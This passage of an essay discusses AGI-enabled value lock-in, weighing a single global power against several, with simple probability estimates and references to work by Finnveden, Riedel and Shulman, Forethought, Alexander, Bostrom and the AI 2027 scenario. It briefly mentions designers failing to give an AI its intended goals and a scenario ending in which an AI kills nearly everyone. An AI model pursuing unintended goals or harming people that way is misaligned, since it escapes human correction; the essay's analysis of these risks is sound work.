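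Perfect control would not help if the original values were wrong. The designers might fail to give the AI the goals they intended, or they might succeed and later discover that those goals left out something important or reflected the prejudices of their time.

### Values that last for millions of years

Bad governments have usually ended because rulers died, successors changed their minds, subjects rebelled or foreigners invaded. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that AGI could remove most of these causes. People could store detailed instructions without errors and have loyal AIs interpret and enforce them. The paper argues that an institution built this way could follow its original aims for millions of years, and perhaps trillions, if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set it up and gave it the means to defend itself.

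This kind of lock-in could start with a treaty, without one country winning a race. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* describes a similar process, in which decision-makers write a constitution, train an AGI to understand and enforce it, and then give the AGI the power to do so. Forethought is not very confident that such events will happen, but considers them likely enough to prepare for.

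A constitution could also lock in a procedure for changing it. An AGI might guarantee fair elections, for example, and leave almost everything else to voters. That is less dangerous than fixing a complete list of values, but the founders would still have to decide who counts as a voter. If people could copy themselves, whoever made the most copies would win elections under a rule of one vote per mind.

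### Tyranny or discoordination

Alexander recognised in 2014 that a single authority risks another Stalin, while a world with no central authority stays stuck in destructive competition. He called this "a really hard problem". The choice between them depends largely on how much harm one bad power could do to the others. Suppose each power has a 10% chance of turning bad, independently of the others.

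| Arrangement | Chance that everything is lost |
|---|---|
| One power | 10% |
| Ten powers, each able to ruin only itself | 1 in 10 billion |
| Ten powers, any of them able to ruin everyone | 65% |

If defence is strong, having several powers is much safer than having one, though on average they still lose a tenth of what they have. If any of them could build a weapon that kills everyone, having one power is safer. Real powers also wouldn't be independent, because they might all rely on the same flawed AI.

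Alexander discussed a related choice in December 2015 in *Should AI Be Open?*, a response to the founding of OpenAI, which then planned to share its work widely. He thought sharing could make sense if AI improved gradually and was easy to control, but would help careless developers finish first if AI improved suddenly and was hard to control.

He later helped Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues write *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario with two endings. In one, rivals keep racing and an AI kills nearly everyone. In the better one, the United States slows down in time, but a small committee ends up overseeing a superintelligence. *AI 2027* says it doesn't endorse many of the choices in that ending.

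The main reason for keeping several powers, given by Bostrom, is that they can correct one another's mistakes. When a country adopts a ruinous economic system, others may overtake it or invade. Its people can leave, or see a better society abroad and demand reform. A singleton would lack these checks because there would be no other powers or societies outside it. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might deliberately keep different societies inside it, though they would survive only as long as it let them.

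For a rough estimate of how much correction could help, suppose each power stays good for 1,000 years on average before turning bad, and its neighbours then take 50 years on average to put it right. In the long run, about 95% of powers are good at any time. A singleton with the same chance of turning bad, but with no neighbours to correct it, has only a 37% chance of staying good for its first 1,000 years. Locking in its values would prevent that decay, but would be a better bet than having several powers only if its founders were more than 95% sure they had chosen the right values.

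This comparison assumes that neighbours push a bad society towards better values. Emigration and the example neighbours set often have this effect, because people move to places where they expect to live better. War and economic competition correct weakness more reliably than cruelty, and kindness can put a society at a disadvantage in both.
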